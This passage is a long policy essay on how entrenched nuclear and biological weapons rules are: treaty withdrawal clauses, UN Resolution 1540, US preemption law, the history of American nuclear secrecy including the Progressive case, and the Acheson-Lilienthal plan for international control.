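Leaving the treaty is much easier. Article X lets each member withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must notify the other members and the UN Security Council three months in advance and describe the events. The words "if it decides" leave the judgment to the withdrawing country. Still, a change in voters' opinions is not an extraordinary event on any natural reading, so a government acting in good faith would need a reason other than the vote.

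When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, it claimed that it owed no further notice because an earlier, suspended notice had already used up most of the required three months. The *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the IAEA's Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, but that the treaty's members had issued no statement on the withdrawal itself. The withdrawal clause evidently doesn't settle who decides whether a withdrawal is valid.

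The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally guaranteed to last only 25 years. Article X required a conference at the end of that period, where a simple majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty for fixed periods or indefinitely. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, giving up any later scheduled vote on whether it should continue.

Article XIII of the Biological Weapons Convention has given the treaty unlimited duration from the start. It also copies the NPT's withdrawal clause almost word for word, including the three months' notice. The convention's amendment rule is simpler than the NPT's, and no government has a veto. Under Article XI, an amendment enters into force once a majority of members accept it, and only for those that do. UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, a page by a UN regional disarmament centre, lists 189 members, so 95 acceptances would be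 enough.

Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention required a conference after five years to review how the Convention was working, taking new science into account. Members have continued to hold review conferences by agreement. These conferences can recommend changes and record how members understand the text, but they cannot amend the Convention by themselves.

### A resolution that countries cannot leave

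A country can refuse to join a treaty, but *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every UN member because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It requires all states to refrain from helping non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such activities and control related materials within their borders.

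*Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) describes how the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. The United States and the United Kingdom discussed the first drafts between themselves, then agreed on a text with the other three permanent members before the ten elected members saw it. The Council held an unusual open meeting at which more than 30 other countries commented. It then made a few changes and approved the resolution unanimously six days after the meeting.

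Several governments objected that the Council was legislating. Its Chapter VII decisions had nearly always dealt with a particular war or country. It had imposed general rules of this kind on all countries only once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. India complained that the Council was both defining the rules and monitoring compliance, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" Some governments would have preferred a treaty, which each country could negotiate and then accept or reject.

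Defenders of the resolution replied that a treaty could take years and that the danger was too pressing to wait. Nick Bostrom makes the same point about slow institutions. This is a reasonable defense of an emergency measure, but the Council put no time limit on the duties. It set one only for the committee that monitors them, whose mandate was initially two years. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Council has extended that mandate until November 2032.

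Pakistan also worried that the text might justify the use of force against a country that failed to comply. The British delegate answered that any enforcement would need a new decision by the Council. The resolution leaves each country to write its own laws and preserves members' rights under the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, which would include the right to withdraw.

A country that withdraws from both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention must still outlaw private nuclear and biological weapons under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which has no withdrawal clause. The Council would need nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member to repeal the resolution. The five permanent members are also the five nuclear-weapon states that can veto amendments to the NPT. For voters in any other country, the resolution is about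 as entrenched as a rule can be, though a parliament that ignored it would probably face little more than criticism.

### State voters and federal preemption

Americans can also try to change these rules in their own states, where a majority is easier to assemble, but federal law mostly prevents states from changing the rules on nuclear safety. The leading case is *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

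In 1976 California's legislature barred the state energy commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act displaced the state law. The Supreme Court agreed that only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so a state moratorium based on fear of accidents would have been invalid. But states kept their traditional power to decide whether they need more electricity, what kind of plants should produce it, and what customers should pay.

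California defended its moratorium on economic grounds, arguing that if the country had nowhere to put its spent fuel, storage pools might fill up and reactors might have to shut down, at an unpredictable cost. The Court accepted this reason and let the law stand. It declined to look for the legislature's true motive, partly because legislators may vote for the same bill for different reasons, and partly because a state that wanted to stop new reactors could refuse them on economic grounds anyway. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought states should also be free to refuse new plants for safety reasons.

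Under the decision, state voters may stop a reactor because it is expensive but not because they think it is dangerous, which gives them an incentive to hide the reason they care about most. California could refuse a plant that federal regulators considered safe, but no state could approve one that they considered unsafe.

Federal law may also preempt state rules on nuclear information. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could displace state laws on AI systems that reveal how to build nuclear weapons. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms. The governor vetoed it in 2024. They reason that the Act has no savings clause, a clause that preserves state law. That is too broad, because the Act does preserve state regulation for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, and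 the Supreme Court relied on this in 1983. But that clause covers nuclear materials and plants, and reading it to let states regulate nuclear secrets would be a stretch.

State and local governments have more freedom to regulate biological laboratories. Gottron and Shea (2009) note in *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* that state and local rules may apply alongside the federal ones. Boston, for example, requires laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens to get a city permit. A city can add requirements like this but cannot exempt a laboratory from federal registration.

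Preemption doesn't protect a rule from the national majority. Congress could at any time give states authority over reactor safety or take away the authority they have now.

### If a majority wanted looser rules

Suppose 60 percent of American voters want to loosen all four sets of rules. They want the government to publish old warhead data, let a friendly country buy American plutonium without IAEA inspections, remove a pathogen from the select agent list, and have the army develop a toxin that disables soldiers without killing them.

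The United States has no national referendum, so these voters would first have to elect people who agree with them. That could take several years, because presidents serve four-year terms and only about a third of the Senate faces election every two years. Any federal policy faces the same delay, so it is more useful to compare what happens once the president, the House and 60 senators all want the change.

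The government could publish the warhead data within days if the Energy and Defense departments found that publication posed no unreasonable risk. The president could settle a disagreement between them. If the departments could not honestly make that finding, Congress could change the standard, and it can act quickly. In March 1933, both houses passed the Emergency Banking Act and Franklin Roosevelt signed it, all in one day.

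The health department could remove the pathogen from the list by rule in perhaps a few months, including time for comments and a reasoned reply. An opponent could sue, and a court might overturn the removal if the department had ignored the criteria in the statute, which do not include popularity. Congress could avoid such a challenge by removing the pathogen itself in a one-sentence statute.

The plutonium sale would take longer. The NPT forbids members to supply plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Amending the treaty would be hopeless, so the president would have to give notice of withdrawal and wait three months. Meanwhile, Congress would have to amend the American export law, which also requires safeguards. Even then, a buyer that belonged to the treaty would still have to accept IAEA inspections, because an American majority can release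 only the United States from the treaty.

To permit the toxin, the president would have to withdraw the United States from two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans toxin weapons, including those that only disable people temporarily, requires 90 days. The two notice periods could run at the same time. Congress would also have to amend the federal laws that make it a crime to develop or possess biological and chemical weapons. Resolution 1540 would still require the amended laws to forbid these weapons to private groups. Using the toxin in war would break a separate treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

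| Change the majority wants | Fastest lawful route | Who in the United States can block it | Shortest lawful time | Main practical barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish old warhead data | Decision by the Energy and Defense departments, or by the president if they disagree | The president, unless Congress overrides a veto | Days | Secrecy |
| Sell plutonium without inspections | Withdrawal from the NPT and a new export law | The president, either house, or 41 senators | Three months | Cost of leaving the treaty |
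| Remove a pathogen from the select agent list | An act of Congress, or an agency rule | For the act: the president, either house, or 41 senators. For the rule: the department or a court | Days by statute, a few months by rule | Low public attention |
| Develop a toxin weapon | Withdrawal from the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and new criminal laws | The president, either house, or 41 senators | Three months | Cost of leaving the treaties, and lack of demand |

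Whether the United States stays in the treaties depends heavily on the president, because the Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, and when members of Congress sued, the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide the question. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. If the president refuses to withdraw, Congress can try to require it by law. In 1986 it overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and directed his administration to end an aviation agreement with South Africa, which it did.

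### Whether the rules are entrenched

None of the four rules is entrenched against a determined national majority in the United States. A presidential veto or 41 senators can block a popular bill in Congress, but these hurdles protect ordinary laws such as dairy subsidies equally well, so they don't distinguish catastrophe rules from other legislation.

The treaties do even worse by Levinson and Sachs's second standard, which compares how hard a rule is to undo with how hard it was to make. In American law, they are easier to undo than to make. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The National Academies Press' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* dates the Senate's consent to December 1974 and President Gerald Ford's ratification to January 1975. Joining therefore took nearly three years and required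 the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, while a president acting alone can withdraw in three months.

A treaty that one official can abandon is a poor way to protect a rule from short-sighted voters, and the official could also abandon it when voters want to keep it. In 2023 Congress addressed that risk for the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of the NATO alliance, by barring presidents from withdrawing without either an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Courts have not settled whether such a law binds a president, and this one covers only NATO.

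The treaties are protected mostly by the reaction a government would expect from other countries. If the United States left the NPT to sell plutonium, its allies might doubt its other promises, and some might reconsider their own decision not to build nuclear weapons. A majority that understood these consequences might well decide to stay. The treaty would then have influenced the voters' decision without taking it away from them, which is easier to defend than secrecy, because voters cannot weigh information that is classified.

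Low public attention is a weaker barrier than either, since it disappears once enough people care. It also keeps loose rules in place as readily as strict ones. Inattention left Brucella on the select agent list for years, and it could just as easily keep a dangerous new pathogen off the list if the responsible officials were not watching.

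## Nuclear secrecy in the archives and the courts

Shapin (2021) points out in *Loose Talk* that secrecy systems undermine themselves, because officials have to keep the papers they guard and historians can read those papers once they are declassified. American nuclear secrecy is therefore well documented for something officials meant to hide, and court records fill some of the gaps.

### Information that is secret from the start

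Most classified information in the United States is secret because an official decided to classify it, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private person produced it.

Quist explains that the Atomic Energy Act allows a private physicist to figure out how a bomb works but forbids her to tell anyone who lacks a clearance. If she has no clearance herself, she may have no right to keep her own notes.

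Senator Brien McMahon's first atomic energy bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but legislators found the two too hard to separate. News of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States broke in early 1946, and the Act that Congress passed that summer restricted nearly everything. Congress loosened the test for releasing data in 1954, when it wanted private companies to build power reactors. Until then, officials could publish data only if doing so would not harm national security. Afterwards, they could accept some risk, as long as it was not "undue".

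Under the 1946 Act, a person who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death. Congress dropped the death penalty in 1969. A lesser crime, with a maximum of ten years in prison, requires no such intent, only reason to believe that the disclosure would injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage.

The government can also ask a federal judge for an injunction, an order that forbids the disclosure before it happens. This power is more unusual than the prison terms, because American courts almost never let the government stop a publication in advance.

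Officials have mostly relied on requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the late 1960s, four companies stopped their research on uranium centrifuges when the Commission asked them to. Quist knew of only one case in which the government sued a private party who refused.

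Requests confirmed to everyone that the material was accurate, so the Commission usually answered outsiders who wrote about bombs with "no comment". Since 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy has been able to decide that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. A secretary first did this in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

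### How physicists began the secrecy and lost control of it

The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the history of American nuclear secrecy in his book *Restricted Data* (2021). In *The legacy of nuclear secrecy in the United States*, he describes it as "ushered in by physicists". The physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold results on nuclear fission in February 1939, because he feared Germany would use them to build a bomb. He could not reach an agreement with the leading French group, and his plan made little headway until American physicists set up their own review committee in 1940.

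The physicists expected to decide for themselves what to withhold and to publish it later. But when the government began funding war research that summer, the scientists who ran it adopted the rule that nobody would learn more than their own task required, because they wanted to convince the military that professors could keep secrets. After the army took over the bomb project in 1942, the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, applied this rule much more strictly and added code names, background checks and deliberate misinformation. Szilard later called the "SECRET" stamp the most powerful weapon ever invented.

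Groves hid the project from Americans as well as from the enemy. He and other officials worried that Congress might refuse to pay for an untested weapon, which eventually cost $2 billion. Shortly before the first bomb was ready, officials had told seven members of Congress about the project, by Groves's count. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, when Soviet spies had already informed Stalin. Groves later admitted as much to Congress, according to *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Wellerstein's book that includes his reply. Groves's censors were better at keeping the secret from journalists, allies and legislators than at catching spies.

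After the war, many of the physicists wanted openness and international control of atomic energy. They lobbied successfully against a bill that would have left the army in charge. Congress created a civilian commission instead, but with the secrecy rules they had opposed. Quist thinks the war had made those rules seem less strange to scientists than they would have in 1939. The physicists had consented to secrecy as a temporary agreement among colleagues during an emergency, but the resulting law was permanent and applied to everyone.

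### The Commission and the Joint Committee

The Atomic Energy Commission took over the American nuclear program from the army in January 1947. Its five members ran the bomb factories and weapons laboratories, and they decided what the public could know about both. From 1954 they also had to encourage private nuclear power while licensing reactors and judging their safety. A commissioner who publicized a danger would have hurt an industry he was legally required to promote.

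The main outside check on the Atomic Energy Commission was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, nine senators and nine representatives who drafted nearly all nuclear legislation. The Commission had to keep them fully informed, but they could not share the secrets with voters. Many of them wanted more bombs and more reactors, so they often pushed the Commission further in the direction it was already going.

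Even Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not know how many bombs the country had. In 1947 the stockpile was so small that David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, left the number out of a document for Truman and recited it from memory. Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, describes a transcript of a secret committee meeting in May 1951, when the members wanted to know the numbers, types and locations of the weapons. They had a legal right to know, but George Marshall, the secretary of defense, had refused an earlier request, arguing that telling them would endanger a country at war.

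The members decided to ask again. They also discussed whether their vault in the Capitol needed more than one policeman to guard it, but balked at paying $50,000 for ten guards. Officials released part of the transcript forty years later. If legislators with top-secret clearances could not find out how many weapons there were to oversee, voters could hardly judge whether there were too many.

More openness would not necessarily have meant fewer weapons. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, secretly recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. The next month a senator, arguing for stricter secrecy on live television, revealed that American scientists were working on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In Wellerstein's account, the public was so eager to stay ahead of the Soviet Union that Truman could hardly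 have refused to approve the hydrogen bomb.

The Commission's control over clearances also gave it power over people. Roebke reports that the FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in less than two years, including students with federal grants. In 1954 the Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that dwelt on his left-wing friends and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy annulled that decision in 2022, fifty-five years after his death.

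### Fallout and the loss of trust

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The boat's 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Lewis Strauss, then the Commission's chairman, told reporters that the islanders seemed well and happy.

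The Commission waited until February 1955 to publish an account of how far dangerous fallout could travel. By then Ralph Lapp, a physicist outside the government, had worked out much of it from Japanese measurements. Fallout was hard to keep secret because it landed on everyone and anyone with the right instruments could measure it. In late 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's baby teeth to test them for strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs as it does calcium. They found that levels had risen sharply in children born after the large tests began.

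Scientists who defended testing argued that fallout added very little to any one person's risk. Critics such as the chemist Linus Pauling, who gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in 1958, replied that a tiny risk spread over the whole world could still kill thousands of people. Both claims could be true, and the dispute was partly about whether a government may impose such a risk to get better weapons. Robert Dahl thought experts had no special right to answer that kind of question.

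In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Two causes were alarm about fallout, which people could measure in their children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had frightened the American and Soviet governments. The treaty ended the harm from fallout but not testing itself, and the United States went on to carry out most of its nuclear tests underground.

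Other disputes lasted much longer. In 1953 thousands of sheep died in Utah and Nevada after nuclear tests upwind. Ranchers sued the government and lost in 1956. In 1982, after congressional investigators found new documents, the same judge ruled that government officials had deceived his court. An appeals court disagreed and overturned his ruling.

The Commission's work on nuclear power added to the distrust. In 1965 it reviewed its estimates of the damage from a severe reactor accident, found them much too low, and did not publish the results. It released the papers in 1973, when critics were preparing to sue for them. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its experts testified to doubts about emergency cooling systems. Their superiors had not disclosed these doubts to the public.

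Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, giving weapons and research to one new agency and reactor licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Quist notes that a major purpose was to separate regulation from promotion. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, partly because critics saw it as an advocate for the industry and partly because other committees wanted its powers.

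Congress found and corrected a fault in the Commission, an insulated body, as Paul Tucker's account of delegation requires, but only twenty years after giving it conflicting duties. Congress also left the secrecy rules almost unchanged. Authority over Restricted Data passed to the new weapons agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy.

### The Progressive case

The only lawsuit over these rules came two years later. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was futile and kept citizens out of the debate. He used encyclopedia articles, other published sources and conversations with physicists to piece together an explanation of how the weapon works. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the explanation.

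On 27 February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), the magazine's lawyer said on 7 March that it would publish unless a court stopped it, the government sued the next day, and Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication the day after that.

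Morland and the editors argued that everything in the article was already public. The government answered that public facts can become secret when someone selects and combines them. In the roundtable on Wellerstein's book, Michael Falcone notes that scholars have called this kind of argument unfalsifiable, since officials can apply it to almost anything. Still, the selection took skill. Hans Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored in 1950, swore that the literature did not reveal the design Morland described.

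Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, accepted Bethe's view. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary idea out of their equation for a chain reaction, a mistake nobody noticed for about a year.

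Warren also had to explain why he was not following the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. He said that the Pentagon Papers concerned past events, that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and that no statute had specifically forbidden publishing them. He saw no reason citizens needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

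He relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would damage the freedom of the press, but people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or reverse a judge. "Only when human life is at stake are such corrections impossible," he wrote. If he wrongly allowed the article, the result could be "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in American history.

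Warren decided the lawsuit on the same premise about irreversible errors that Nick Bostrom uses. He compared the worst outcomes on each side without estimating how likely they were. He had already found that the article might at most help a country build the bomb sooner. Annihilation would require many further steps. A judge who reasons this way can forbid any publication remotely connected to a catastrophe.

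Warren was uneasy about the decision. Before ruling, he had offered the parties a panel of five mediators with security clearances, including two weapons scientists and two media representatives. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested an out-of-court settlement and warned that similar conflicts could arise over recombinant DNA. According to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), the magazine's lawyer answered that its editors would not negotiate over their right to publish.

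The case then collapsed over six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's main weapons laboratory. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren's second published order in the case, records that he heard arguments behind closed doors in June on lifting the injunction. He kept the injunction in place. In July the Supreme Court declined to speed up the appeal.

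Meanwhile, other people were working out the same design, including Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, who described it in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. Shortly before, a Justice Department lawyer had admitted that "nobody could know, what was out there". *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November (Parker, 2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*).

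Because the government dropped its case, no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows Congress to make a private person's ideas secret from birth. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit gave no reasons and wrote essentially only the word "dismissed", so Jonathan Hunt is mistaken when he writes in the roundtable that an appeals court invalidated Restricted Data as a concept. Other judges can still cite Warren's opinion, but none has to follow it.

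Warren had predicted that publishing Morland's article would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage." Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1979. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, which many experts doubt, and North Korea made the same claim more credibly in 2017. Nobody has shown that either country relied on the article, so the prediction seems wrong, at least about how quickly the damage would occur.

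### What the secret files contained

Morland's supporters believed, correctly, that officials were also hiding things unrelated to bomb designs. In 1986, after pressure from residents and journalists, the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages on its plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington state. The documents showed that in December 1949 the plant had deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine into the air to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium factories from a distance. Officials did not warn the people living downwind, who learned of it 36 years later.

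Roebke also mentions that the Commission suppressed documents about doctors who had injected patients with plutonium to study its effects. Between 1945 and 1947 they injected 18 people, most of whom probably didn't know what they were receiving. Roebke calls the patients terminally ill, but several lived for decades. In April 1947 an official wrote that nobody should release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and he wanted such papers classified as secret.

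That memo is the clearest evidence for Dahl's suspicion about guardians, because it gives public opinion and lawsuits as the reasons for secrecy and mentions no enemy. Such frank documents are rare. Officials could usually say that a paper touched on national security, and judges tended to believe them.

Sudha Setty, a law professor writing in the roundtable, illustrates this with *United States v. Reynolds*, a case about ordinary military secrecy. Three widows sued over a 1948 military plane crash and asked for the accident report. The government refused, and in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled in its favor without looking at the report. Officials declassified the report in the 1990s, and it contained evidence of negligence and, in Setty's view, no military secrets. A federal appeals court still ruled in 2005 that the government had not committed fraud.

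In 1990, Congress began to compensate some of the people the nuclear program had exposed to radiation. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, it apologized to uranium miners and to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests, and offered payments to those who later developed certain diseases. For many, this came more than thirty years after the exposure.

### An attempt at repair

Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary under Bill Clinton, tried to win back public trust by releasing information before anyone forced her to. At a press conference on 7 December 1993, she announced that the United States had carried out 204 undisclosed nuclear tests, about a fifth of all its tests. She also published figures on plutonium production and acknowledged the plutonium injections, which *The Albuquerque Tribune* had just described in a series naming several of the patients. Her department renamed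 its Office of Classification the Office of Declassification.

Clinton appointed a committee to investigate the experiments. It reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 between 1944 and 1974. Most used doses too small to do much harm, but researchers had often failed to get proper consent. The committee also found that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. Clinton apologized on 3 October 1995, the day a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, and the apology got little press coverage.

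In 1998 the department adopted a rule that officials should release information if there was significant doubt about the need to keep it secret. Quist doubts that the Atomic Energy Act allows this, because the Act makes information secret by definition and lets officials release it only after judging the risk. If he is right, the department cannot make the system much more open without a new statute.

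In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the government kept far too many secrets and protected the important ones badly. But in October 1998 Congress ordered officials to recheck historical records for nuclear information before releasing them. In 1999 a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and some Republicans accused O'Leary of having given secrets away. Congress extended the checks to files already open to the public.

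By 2006 officials had reviewed about 200 million pages and withdrawn several thousand. Around the same time, they were blacking out Cold War missile totals that earlier secretaries of defense had announced in public. But in 2010 the government disclosed that it had 5,113 warheads, the kind of number that Marshall had refused to give the Joint Committee.

O'Leary's initiative suggests that a secretive agency can admit old wrongs without any obvious damage to national security. It also hurt the agency's reputation, since many people first learned of the experiments through it. The initiative depended on one secretary and a president who supported her.

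### Did secrecy slow the spread of weapons?

*Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a government guide to spotting unmarked secrets, gives the official justification for nuclear secrecy: nuclear weapons are so destructive that the country needs extraordinary measures to slow their spread. Critics reply that capable countries got the bomb anyway, and that secrecy mostly protected officials from blame.

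The best evidence for the official view comes from 1940, before the government was involved. One of the papers American physicists withheld reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Quist thinks publishing the American paper might have changed the German program considerably. Some historians are less sure, because German officials also worried about the cost of pure graphite.

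Later evidence for the value of secrecy is weaker. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, gave detailed design information to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, two historians in the roundtable, take from Wellerstein's book that spying sped up the Soviet program only a little, if at all. If so, keeping the secrets would hardly have delayed it. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years.

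Wellerstein argues that export controls, diplomacy and treaties matter more than information, and has called nuclear secrecy "at best a form of 'security theatre'". He has also written that he still doesn't know whether secrecy works. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan's career gives some reason for that caution. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Libya never built a bomb, even though it bought centrifuge parts and a warhead design.

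Secrecy can probably delay a country that is still looking for the right approach, but it does much less against one that already has the industry and the will. Delay can be valuable, as Warren said, and that justifies hiding reactor data in 1940 or centrifuge designs in 1970, but not the plutonium injections, which would have been useless to a foreign weapons designer. Officials used the same classification system for both kinds of information, so both readings can be right about different files.

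Nobody can tell from the archives whether officials used secrecy more often to hide embarrassing information or to protect dangerous information. Reviewers release the papers they consider harmless and hold back those that could still help someone build a weapon, so historians may see a larger share of the embarrassing secrets than of the dangerous ones. But officials may also have destroyed embarrassing papers or never written them. Wellerstein, who has chosen not to seek a clearance, cannot check the papers that are still classified.

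The larger difficulty is that we can't compare this world with one without nuclear secrecy. An engineer abroad who gave up because he lacked a crucial fact probably left no record of it in an American archive. Secrecy may also have encouraged the spread of weapons. In 1946 a State Department committee proposed that an international authority control uranium and nuclear plants, after which knowledge about them could be widely shared. The United States tried to keep the bomb secret instead, which Lebovic and Mistry think helped sour relations with the Soviet Union. Shapin adds that supporters of international control had predicted such secrecy would lead to an arms race, and that they were right. But Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduces the roundtable, thinks it very unlikely that Stalin would have supported international control so early.

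## Weapons-usable material and the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

### The plan for international ownership

In 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, then the department's second-ranking official, proposed international control of atomic energy. The committee left most of the thinking to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal. The department published their proposal that March, and historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

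The consultants first considered a simpler scheme, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check its plants. They rejected it because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. Governments would also worry that a rival with such plants could switch to weapons, and would build plants of their own as a precaution.

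The consultants wanted to take the dangerous activities away from countries. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that produced plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under license. This would make inspection easier, because any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but other governments would see this and could seize the plants on their own territory.

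Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. His version of June 1946, the Baruch Plan, added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls later, and he insisted on keeping the veto. In December a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the plan got no further.

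The Soviet Union was already building a bomb, and the Baruch Plan would have let foreign inspectors into the country while the United States kept its monopoly. Acheson thought the clause on punishments was pointless, since punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. Soviet leaders also expected to lose nearly every vote in the Authority, because most UN members then sided with the United States. They saw an authority that no national majority could overrule as rule by a foreign majority. Anyone who proposes putting a dangerous technology under a world body, such as an IAEA for AI, has to answer this objection.

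### The bargain of 1970

By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The IAEA already existed, but it had grown out of Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and it had to promote that technology as well as inspect it. It ran no mines or enrichment plants. Governments had chosen to run their own plants under international inspection, which the consultants had advised against.

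The NPT extended this arrangement to most of the world. It recognizes five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), a commentary from the British nuclear policy think tank BASIC, explains that these members received in return a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

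Article VI of the treaty has no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that members must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as hold them, but it didn't say by when.

India refused to join and called the treaty discriminatory, and one of its foreign ministers later wrote of "nuclear apartheid". The treaty does treat countries unequally, since a country's duties depend on whether it tested a bomb before a cutoff date. The best defense of the treaty is that the five would not have given up their weapons in 1968, so the alternative was no treaty. A government with no bomb program could reasonably decide that its neighbors' promises mattered more than its own freedom to build a bomb, especially if the five eventually disarmed. But some governments joined under pressure. West Germany did not ratify until 1975 and Japan not until 1976, after long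 debates at home about whether the terms were fair.

### How safeguards work

A member without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material. Each plant records what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and the government sends the figures to the agency. It also sends the design of the plant, so that inspectors know where someone could remove material. Inspectors visit the plant, measure and sample the material, and compare the results with the records. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved the material, which they call maintaining "continuity of knowledge". If they lose that continuity, they have to establish again what the country has.

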